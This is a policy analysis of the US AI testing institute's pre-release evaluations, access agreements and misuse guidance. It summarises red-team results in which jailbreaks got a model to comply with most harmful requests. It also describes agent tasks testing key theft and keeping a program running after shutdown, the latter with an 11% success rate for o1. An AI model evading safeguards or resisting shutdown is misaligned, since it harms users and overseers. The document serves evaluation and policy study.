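Supporters of a statute want testing to survive a change of president or commerce secretary. Obernolte and Trahan made a broader version of this argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They noted wide agreement that Trump's voluntary review of new models was an important step, but said many people doubted whether the country's laws could keep up. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that companies and governments face uncertainty without a clear statute. Companies also cannot assume that a voluntary system will stay voluntary. The Congressional Research Service reported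 that by July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Even a statute can be temporary. Section 102 of the draft would have expired after three years, and the Cato Institute questioned whether it made sense to set up so much for such a short period.

A statute could also make the institute more independent, depending on how Congress wrote it. The draft would have let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council, but it left the director's appointment to the commerce secretary and set no fixed term. It also allowed CAISI to charge large developers fees, which would have shifted some of the institute's dependence from Congress to the companies whose models it tested.

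Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security + Technology, raised a related concern in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* about OpenAI's proposed federal law, under which CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies being tested. She suggested that the government could instead hire the talent and acquire the access it lacks. She thought a government-run system might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

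The strongest argument for a statute is that it could guarantee access to models. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) praised the memorandum four days after the signing but called for "compulsory requirements for safe AI". By June 2026, two of the companies that would have to comply also wanted mandatory tests. OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate models before release but have no power to block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan pointed out that such a rule would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

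The Trump administration has defended the voluntary approach. When Lutnick renamed the institute, he said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409. Opponents of licensing worry that requiring a government permit would delay new models and favour companies that can afford the process. Khan, who does not oppose mandatory tests, acknowledged that the cost could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier.

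Voluntary testing can also adapt faster than binding rules. The institute can change a test as soon as it learns of a new danger, but an agency changing a rule normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give officials 180 days to write the first rules, and any later increase in the size thresholds would take at least another 180 days to come into force. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so assessors can update their methods.

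Another reason to keep testing voluntary is that a developer may show the institute more if it trusts officials not to use the information against it. Obernolte and Trahan accepted this reasoning in their draft, which would bar governments from regulating companies based on information the companies had volunteered. But trust helps only with companies that take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers declined. The institute's testing under the memorandum had the same weakness, and developers with worrying models had the most reason to refuse.

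## Getting access to unreleased models

The institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. On 29 August 2024, eight weeks before Biden signed the national security memorandum, the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

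Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop noted that the new agreements went further by letting government staff review the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company that stopped supplying models would have broken a public promise, but the institute probably could not have sued.

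OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for pre-release testing to happen "at the national level", SC Media reported. OpenAI later wrote in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state could fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. Schwartz suggested in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since a government agency's approval would help customers trust the company, and it would want that approval before its rivals got it.

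### From agreement to release

Once a developer has signed a memorandum, it has to tell the institute when a model is coming. Little is public about this step. In its announcement, NIST promised access to "major" new models but did not define "major" or specify how much notice a company had to give. Unless the memoranda define the term, the company decides which models count.

The next matter is the form of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies, ranks the access that outside testers can get before release in five levels:

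1. the standard programming interface, with the filters that ordinary users face;
2. the same interface with the safety filters switched off;
3. a base model, or a "helpful-only" model that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests;
4. an interface for fine-tuning the model without safety checks;
5. direct access to the weights, or to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working), with the ability to change them.

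At the first level, testers learn what a member of the public could get out of the model. But if the model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, they still do not know whether it could. A helpful-only model removes most of that doubt. The last two levels also let testers retrain the model, as a determined adversary might.

Two companies have described the access they gave testers. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it supplied versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then adapt it to stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them prototypes of its safeguards, design details, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). The teams were in touch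 daily during critical phases. Anthropic did not distinguish between what the American and British testers received.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, describes the two institutes' access separately. The American institute got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and studied how it was built. It ran test attacks on the product after release. The British institute, working on safeguards against biological misuse, got helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI also turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

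The American institute may still have had deeper access for other tests. OpenAI had worked with it for more than a year on cyber, chemical and biological tests, but did not describe the access it gave for those.

The length of the testing period is also mostly undisclosed. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* refers to "a limited period" of access before OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024. The American and British institutes tested it together and gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that they had tested a pre-deployment version and that an updated version might produce different findings.

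After receiving the feedback, the developer decides whether to release the model. The two institutes told readers not to treat their o1 results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. Nothing in NIST's announcement of the 2024 agreements gave the institute a veto or required a company to fix what the testers found. Still, OpenAI fixed the flaws that the institute reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

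### What better access costs

More time lets testers try more attacks and check surprising results, but developers now release models often. One tracker cited by R&D World (2026) put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review, the longest Executive Order 14409 provides for, would take up about three-fifths of the 2026 gap.

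Testers can avoid some of the delay by starting on early versions while the developer is still training the model. Anthropic gave the institutes access at various stages of development, and OpenAI did not tie the British institute's biosecurity work to any single launch. But an early version may behave differently from the finished product. For the federal reviews that began under Executive Order 14409, officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Testing those models should give a better picture of what the public will get, but it leaves less time to make changes before launch.

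Deeper access puts more of the company's secrets at risk. A laboratory that lends out its weights has to rely on someone else's computer security, and its list of known weaknesses would be useful to a spy. Technology may ease this problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement with a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. Such software is meant to let one party test another's model without either having to hand over everything it holds. This could also protect the government's secret test questions.

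Tests with deep access also overstate how easily a member of the public could break in. Testers who can read a monitor's reasoning and cannot be banned will find weaknesses that an ordinary attacker would struggle to reach, a point OpenAI made about the British tests. Developers can still use these findings to strengthen their defences.

The institute faces a similar tradeoff in deciding what to publish. Publishing every weakness would give companies a reason to show it less, but publishing nothing would leave outsiders relying on the companies' own accounts, which can be incomplete. OpenAI's report on o1, for example, mentioned the two institutes' tests but not the results, which the institutes published separately.

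In June 2026, administration officials told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research by November. Companies may speak more freely to an institute that publishes nothing, but outsiders then can't tell whether they do.

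### The agreements of May 2026

The institute's next agreements with leading developers came on 5 May 2026, more than eighteen months after Biden signed the memorandum and a month before Trump rescinded it. The new partners were Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also disclosed that the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". Neither account identifies which clauses changed.

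The two announcements do allow a rough comparison.

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with revised terms for the earlier partners |
| Timing of access | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Models with reduced or no safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" provide them |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
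| Testers | The institute | The institute, with evaluators from across government |
| Joint research | Measuring capabilities and risks, and reducing risks | Assessing capabilities and improving AI security |
| Feedback | Suggested safety improvements, with the British institute | Information-sharing to support voluntary product improvements |
| Foreign competition | Not mentioned | Agreements to help government understand it |

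The basic offer of early access stayed the same. The clearest addition is classified testing, which the NSA and the Energy Department would need for their parts of the memorandum. The announcement also shifts the emphasis from safety to national security and competition with other countries, and it leaves out the British institute. Microsoft signed a separate agreement with Britain at the same time, so British involvement continued.

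Some of the differences may lie only in what NIST chose to announce. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to supply models with few or no guardrails, and that the administration did not disclose the details of the 2026 agreements.

Microsoft gave a little more detail in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, saying it would work with NIST on shared datasets, frameworks and workflows for probing unexpected behaviour and misuse. This should make tests easier to repeat. It also means that a company is helping to design the methods the government may use on its models, much as Khan feared would happen under OpenAI's proposed federal law.

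NIST added that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total also includes tests done after release, and the announcement does not list the models, so it is not possible to tell from the announcement how often developers gave the institute access to a model before release.

### Who stayed outside

When Biden signed the memorandum, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had no announced testing agreement with the institute. For most of the time the memorandum was in effect, the institute therefore had no standing arrangement for early access to several of the country's leading models.

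Meta still had not signed when Trump rescinded it. Later that June, the administration was emailing Meta to press it to submit its best models, according to The Next Web's summary of New York Times reporting. The summary, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), called Meta the only major American developer still holding out. Meta had long published the weights of its Llama models, but it had more to keep secret after releasing a closed model, Muse Spark, in April. Quartz (2026) reported a spokesman's statement that Meta was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

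Meta attended a White House meeting in August on the new federal reviews, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reported that the companies there agreed to the proposed arrangement. That arrangement was a separate framework, and neither Meta nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced an agreement with the institute since.

The institute can freely download open-weight models, but only after their release. The August framework seems to have left these models out, according to Nolan's sources. Some people thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

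The exemption also covers the Chinese models that most concern the US government, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. None of the agreements announced in 2024 or 2026 was with a Chinese developer. The institute tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, using nine public benchmarks and one of its own, but had no part in preparing the model for release.

### Whether companies can choose what to show

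Critics object that a developer chooses what is tested and when, so it could offer a model it expects to do well, supply a version that differs from the final product, or invite testers in too late to change anything. After OpenAI released o1, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, hoped that the two institutes had been able to test the released version, and thought it "very bad" if they had not. The institutes' warning about updated versions suggests his concern was reasonable.

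A company can also use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. Nolan said that many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked internal use. Some developers shared unreleased models with the institute, but the published terms did not require them to.

Companies reply that they have good reasons to be open. Microsoft, like Kelly, points to the government's expertise in national security. OpenAI says ongoing work with testers can go deeper than a single test before launch. Anthropic's account is stronger evidence of candour, since the company gave testers its list of known weaknesses and then publicly reported that the testers had broken its safeguards. The British AI Security Institute says such work is meant to inform governments and help developers improve their security, so companies also benefit from giving access.

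The agreements at least give officials independent measurements that they would not otherwise have. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, delays from compulsory tests could also favour foreign developers.

These replies show that some companies gave testers a great deal of access. They do not settle the objection, because the companies chose which cases to describe, and their accounts would not include a model that nobody offered for testing. To check for selection bias, an outsider would need a list of every major model and a list of those the institute tested early, with versions and dates, but NIST has published only a total.

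Political pressure may limit developers' choice more than the agreements do. In June 2026 the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The following month, OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, Fortune reported. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other developers would probably be more reluctant to refuse a request.

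### The grade for the point-of-contact task

The institute fulfilled its duty to serve as the main point of contact for voluntary testing, and did so on time. The memorandum set no deadline, and the institute already had agreements with two leading developers when the duty began. It used one of those agreements to test o1 within weeks, and had added three more companies before the rescission. Meta's absence does not lower the grade, because Biden only required the institute to be available to willing developers.

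## Testing two models before release

The memorandum gave the institute until 22 April 2025 to "pursue" tests of at least two frontier models before their developers released them. The institute and its British counterpart published two such tests, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. But Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so meeting the minimum of two may depend on a third test, of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic described that test in three sentences.

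### How the two institutes tested

The institutes ran separate tests on each model and helped each other improve the methods and interpret the results. They tested both models on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and tested safeguards only in the upgraded Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists the techniques: questions with known answers, tasks the model carried out as an agent, experts probing the model by hand, and red-teaming.

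An agent here is a model connected to software tools. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of the tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the program ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the record. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. For hacking tasks, the tools included Ghidra, which translates compiled software back into human-readable code.

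A model can fail such a test because the set-up is clumsy, so staff ran practice tasks first, checked the results for faults, and adjusted the instructions and tools before the scored runs. They still had little time, and they spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their report on the upgraded Sonnet that both limits could make the model look weaker than it would be in real use.

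Many of the scores are Pass@10, the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it failed. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt.

The table gives the main scores, with the best score among the comparison models in brackets. The upgraded Sonnet was compared with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test used all three. The o1 test added the upgraded Sonnet as a comparison model.

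| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (Pass@10) | American institute | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level (Pass@10) | British institute | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (Pass@10) | British institute | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning programs | American institute | 57% (46%) | 48% (49%) |
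| Software engineering (Pass@1) | British institute | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (Pass@1) | British institute | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

### Hacking

The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. Each requires the model to break into or decode something to find a hidden piece of text, which a computer can check automatically. Each model got ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 steps per attempt.

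The time the first team took to solve each challenge in the competitions also provides a rough human benchmark. Neither the upgraded Sonnet nor o1 solved any challenge that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes. The longest had taken almost 25 hours.

o1 solved everything that any comparison model solved, plus three challenges in cryptography. It solved one of those three on all ten attempts, another on three and the last only once. Extra steps also helped it more. Halving the limit from 100 steps to 50 would have cost the upgraded Sonnet less than one percentage point, but o1 kept solving more challenges after the other models had levelled off. A longer test might therefore have found more in o1.

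Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's attempts and advised on how realistic the challenges were. The National Institutes of Health and DHS also helped NIST with the biology tests. This was some of the cooperation between agencies that Biden had asked for in the memorandum, though the work was unclassified.

The British institute had 47 tasks of its own. Outside and in-house experts had written 32 of them privately, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Reviewers rated each task by the skill it needed. Most needed either a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, or an "apprentice", who has one to three years in the field. A few needed a practitioner or an expert, and none needed the skills of a government hacking team.

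The upgraded Sonnet solved nearly all the easiest tasks and about a third of the apprentice ones. o1 did slightly worse than Sonnet at both levels, but within the margin of error. (The summary in the o1 report gives o1 46% at apprentice level. The detailed results and NIST's own summary both give 36%.)

British testers also helped the upgraded Sonnet retry some tasks it had failed. In one case they supplied the right line of attack and partly written code, and the model still could not produce a working exploit. This failure is more informative than an unaided one, because a real attacker would help the model too.

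### Biology

For biology, the American institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research skills. Of these, 600 were about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and the rest covered laboratory procedures, figures, tables and DNA cloning. Scientists with PhDs had also answered LAB-Bench questions, so the institute could compare the models with experts.

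The upgraded Sonnet did about as well as the experts on tables and slightly better on sequences, where it could use Python programs for handling genetic data. It did clearly worse on the rest. o1 matched the experts only on tables. When the institute took o1's most common answer from 20 attempts, o1 also matched them on cloning, but there were only 33 cloning questions.

Multiple choice makes a test easier, because a model can rule out bad answers even when it can't work out the right one. When the institute tested o1, it rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to supply the answers. Most of the models, including o1, then scored lower. Some of o1's mistakes were tiny, such as giving 380 instead of 379 for the length of a piece of DNA, so the lower score probably understates its ability to work through the problems.

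These are ordinary laboratory skills, useful for making medicines as well as weapons. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that the US tests of the upgraded Sonnet had not covered knowledge of biological weapons. After testing o1, US AISI was still uncertain how the model's biological skills would translate into real risks. It wanted better question sets and laboratory studies in which people try the work with AI assistance. UK AISI also had biology findings on both models but did not publish them.

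### Software and AI development

To measure how well the models could improve other AI models, the American institute used MLAgentBench, in which an agent receives a machine-learning problem, usually with a working program, and has to make the solution more accurate or faster. One program identifies marine wildlife in undersea photographs. The institute converted each result to a common scale:

score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

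Scores ran from 0%, for an agent that improved nothing, to 100%, for one that matched the best human. The institute raised lower results to 0% and cut higher ones to 100%. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, ahead of the older Sonnet at 46% (the report's summary gives 48%). In the second round of testing, o1 scored 48%, about the same as o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet.

The British tasks took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. Both models could do many of the shorter ones, such as repairing a faulty Linux server. On the machine-learning tasks, such as finding bugs in a training run, the upgraded Sonnet scored 5% in the first report and o1 scored 2% in the second.

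The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to add ways for it to recover from errors. On a set of tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, it succeeded 24% of the time, against 73% for o1-preview, the earlier and generally weaker model. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. The results may therefore reflect the early version more than the product OpenAI was about to release.

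### Safeguards

The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The American institute used publicly available jailbreaks and got harmful answers to most of its requests.

The British institute reused an attack it had developed against the older Sonnet, without changing it. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 78% of the time on the first try and 98% of the time within five tries. The attack did not make the model less capable, as the model answered about 60% of a set of hard science questions correctly with or without the jailbreak. When the model worked as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

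NIST said these results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and noted that companies have other ways to stop misuse, which the institutes did not test. Even so, with safeguards this weak, a determined user could probably get the model to do most of what it did in the capability tests.

### How much the differences mean

The institutes gave standard errors with their averages to estimate how much a score might have changed with different tasks of the same kind. In the o1 report, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. o1 scored 45% on 40 hacking challenges, so its standard error was √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39), or about 8 percentage points. It led the next-best models by 10 points, and their standard errors were almost as large as o1's.

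All the models attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that the others did, plus three more. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the figures above, which alone would make the lead look doubtful, but the improvement is still on only a few challenges.

Scores on the smaller groups of tasks are less reliable. The British institute had 13 or 14 tasks at apprentice level, depending on the report, so solving one more task raises a score by seven or eight percentage points. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at that level in the first report and 46% in the second.

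Its other scores also changed. Its score on the machine-learning benchmark fell from 57% to 49% after the American institute allowed more attempts and steps, and its success rate on one British task rose from 20% to 60%. The standard errors don't account for changes in how the testers set up an agent. The gaps of a few points in the table are too small to rank the models, and the institutes warned against using the comparisons that way.

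### The tests against the memorandum's list

The memorandum listed the abilities that the tests had to assess. The published results cover them unevenly.

| Ability in the memorandum | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with offensive cyber operations | Covered by both institutes | Covered by both institutes |
| Speeding up biological weapons development | Ordinary laboratory skills only | Ordinary laboratory skills only |
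| Speeding up chemical weapons development | Willingness to answer, but not ability | Not covered |
| Carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously | Partly, through hacking and phishing tasks | Partly, through hacking, phishing and shutdown tasks |
| Automating the development and deployment of such models | Partly, through general machine-learning tasks | Partly, through general machine-learning tasks |

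Chemical weapons are the clearest gap in the testing. The British safeguard tests included requests about them, but the graders checked only whether the upgraded Sonnet complied, not whether its answers were right. The institute was still not in breach, because the White House had asked for tests on "biological and/or chemical weapons".

Autonomous malicious behaviour is harder to judge. The hacking challenges count to some extent, since the model worked through them without human help. In one British task, the agent had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface that would steal users' access keys. In another, used in the o1 report, it had to ensure that a program would write a certain value to a file after the agent had been shut down, while an adversary tried to prevent this. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts. The memorandum covered only capabilities, and these tasks measure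 what a model can do when instructed, not whether it would do such things unprompted.

The tests of AI development fit the memorandum better. Both reports give the example of a model that cannot help with cyberattacks but can help develop another model that can, which is very close to the memorandum's concern. But the tasks involved harmless programs, and the agents did not have to deploy a finished model.

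### Which tests fell within the 180 days

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after the institutes had given the company their initial findings. The tests that mattered for the release were therefore over when Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also describes the joint testing in the past tense. One passage of the institutes' report dates the release to 10 October, apparently by mistake, but that date would put the tests even earlier. The institutes published their results on 19 November, but the memorandum called for tests before release and set no deadline for publishing the results.

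The earlier test of the upgraded Sonnet counts if "Within 180 days of the date of this memorandum" means only that the institute had to have tested two models by 22 April 2025. The more natural reading is that the work had to happen between the memorandum's date and that deadline, since an order to "pursue" something normally refers to future work. The White House also had reason to know about the Sonnet test, and if its staff had meant to include it, they would have been asking the institute to test only one more model.

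OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 42 days into the period. The institutes compared it with the October version of Sonnet, using the copy on Amazon's cloud service, so at least some of the testing probably took place after 22 October. That makes one model within the period, when the memorandum called for "at least two". Its loose wording might have excused the shortfall if other developers had refused testing.

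The second model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, 123 days after Biden signed the memorandum and 57 days before the deadline. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports that the American and British institutes tested it before release under voluntary agreements. The model's training data ran to November 2024, so this testing must have taken place after the signing.

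The card gives much less detail about this test than the institutes had published about the other two. It lists no tasks or scores and does not separate the American work from the British. The test covered the areas in Anthropic's own safety policy: cyberattacks, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As described, this coverage is closer to the memorandum's list than that of either published test. Anthropic had made six versions of the model during development, and the passage on the institutes does not identify which ones they received.

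Anthropic used the test's findings when it chose which of its safety standards to apply to the model. It settled on ASL-2, but thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic's own trials had found that the tested model gave people some help with tasks that stood in for weapons work.

OpenAI released several more models before the deadline, including o3-mini in January, the research agent described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) in February, and o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. The count of tested models had already reached two, so any institute tests of these would only have added to it.

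The target of two models was modest. OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models every few months, so the institute only had to keep using its existing agreements to meet it.

### After the deadline

The institute kept testing models after April 2025, through a change of name and the new administration's change of priorities. By May 2026, NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, or more than two a month since the upgraded Sonnet. That total includes tests after release, so the rate isn't directly comparable with two pre-release tests in six months.

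Anthropic and OpenAI have described changes they made to their products because of the testing. Anthropic used weaknesses that the American and British testers found to strengthen its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and OpenAI made repairs to ChatGPT Agent. It is harder to show that the 2024 tests led to changes, because the published reports on the upgraded Sonnet and o1 do not record any that either company made in response.

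Joint testing with Britain has been less secure, since a developer's past cooperation does not guarantee access to its next model. In September 2026, three months after Trump rescinded the memorandum, Anthropic declined to give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The decision reportedly worried the British government.

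Neither of the 2024 reports is any guide to what current models can do. Epoch AI's *o1*, a page in the research group's database of models, ranks o1 first of the 86 models tracked at the time of its release, which confirms that the institute had tested a frontier model. o1 has since dropped to 124th of 248. It scored 31% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on which the best score is now 99%.

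### The grade for the two-model task

The institute tested o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet before their release and within the memorandum's 180-day deadline, although the memorandum required it only to pursue such tests. The upgraded Sonnet would make a third model, but the institute met the requirement on time without it.

There is better evidence for how many tests the institute ran than for what they covered. The o1 report touches on every item on the memorandum's list, if biology alone satisfies the weapons item, but it addresses biological weapons and malicious autonomy only indirectly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic listed the subjects tested, but no results are public. These gaps do not lower the grade because the White House did not specify how thorough the "preliminary" tests had to be. The institute also had to give its findings to the national security adviser before each release, but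 no public record shows whether it did.

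## Writing the guidance, the benchmarks and the yearly report

Besides testing models, the institute had to produce guidance for developers by 22 April 2025, along with benchmarks or other methods for measuring general capabilities. Its first yearly report to the president was due on 21 July. The institute had already published a draft of the guidance three months before Biden signed the memorandum.

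### Two drafts of the guidance

NIST released that draft on 26 July 2024 as part of its work under Executive Order 14110. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), the institute dealt with one kind of danger, people deliberately using a model to cause harm. Its examples included weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of people who had not consented.

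More than 70 experts sent comments, and the institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists the main changes. The institute added an appendix on measuring misuse risk, one on cyberattacks, and one on chemical and biological weapons. It also added advice for developers of open models and for other businesses, such as cloud providers and app stores. It put more emphasis throughout on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools.

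A footnote in the second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) cites the paragraph of the memorandum that ordered the guidance, so the institute clearly had this task in mind.

One of the changes gave developers more freedom. In the first draft, the institute advised them to decide what level of misuse risk they would find unacceptable and to set a threshold for each threat. In the second, it instead advised them to match each expected capability to suitable safeguards, taking into account their own tolerance for risk. It still suggested delaying a model's development if no available safeguard was good enough.

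Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, which left 38 days to finish the guidance. The institute appears to have left it as a draft. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called it a draft, but relied on information from August 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), a paper on testing whether models help people make weapons, cites the second draft. That citation is fairly weak evidence, but a researcher in the field would normally cite a final version if there were one.

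### How a developer would use it

The guidance has seven objectives, each with suggested practices and a list of records to keep. Before training, the developer forecasts what the new model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use, which the institute calls proxy models. It then writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, what steps they would have to take, where the model would help, and what harm could follow.

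Next, the developer estimates how much risk the model adds. The appendix on cyberattacks has a worked example. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attack requires. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so an attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion:

added risk = (1.25 × baseline) − baseline = 0.25 × baseline

The baseline is the harm that this type of attack already causes. The institute warned that the real effect is unlikely to be so simple. The increase would be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into than the earlier ones, or larger if cheaper attacks attract new attackers.

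The developer also has to protect the model from theft. If safety depends on keeping the weights secret, the institute advised against developing the model until the risk of theft is low enough.

Testing starts with cheap automated questions and moves to more expensive methods if the results are worrying or unclear. For chemical and biological risks, the institute described four methods:

- automated benchmarks, usually with hundreds or thousands of questions;
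- practical tasks, such as writing a laboratory protocol, which experts grade;
- open-ended questioning by experts;
- uplift studies, which compare people working with the model to people working without it.

An uplift study in a real laboratory gives the best evidence, but it is slow and expensive, and making a dangerous virus to test a model would be reckless. The institute suggested using a harmless virus that is technically similar. It also advised looking closely at the best performers, since a model can help a few people a great deal even when the average improvement is small.

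A developer without a laboratory can compare its model with one that somebody else has studied. If its model does much worse than the other on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, it probably poses less risk.

Before release, a red team tries to get past the safeguards, with at least as much information as a real attacker would have. The developer should leave a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after the model comes out. The developer should then watch for misuse, promise not to sue outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and publish regular reports on its methods and results.

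These steps are sensible, and large developers were already taking some of them. But the institute set no pass mark, so two companies could follow the same advice, get the same test results and make opposite decisions about release.

### The second draft against the memorandum's list

Biden had listed five topics for the guidance.

| Topic in the memorandum | Coverage in the second draft |
|---|---|
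| Measuring capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons or automated hacking | Covered in detail, in three appendices |
| Societal risks, such as harassment and impersonation | Partly covered, mainly through sexual images of children and of people who had not consented |
| Developing safeguards against misuse | Covered, with a table of examples |
| Testing whether safeguards work | Covered, mainly through red-teaming |
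| Managing risk from before development through release | Covered, but only for misuse |

Societal risk is the main gap among the five. The draft has long appendices on weapons and hacking, but none on harassment or impersonation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, welcomed the institute's clearer statement of the draft's limited scope, and also pointed out that the draft would not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination.

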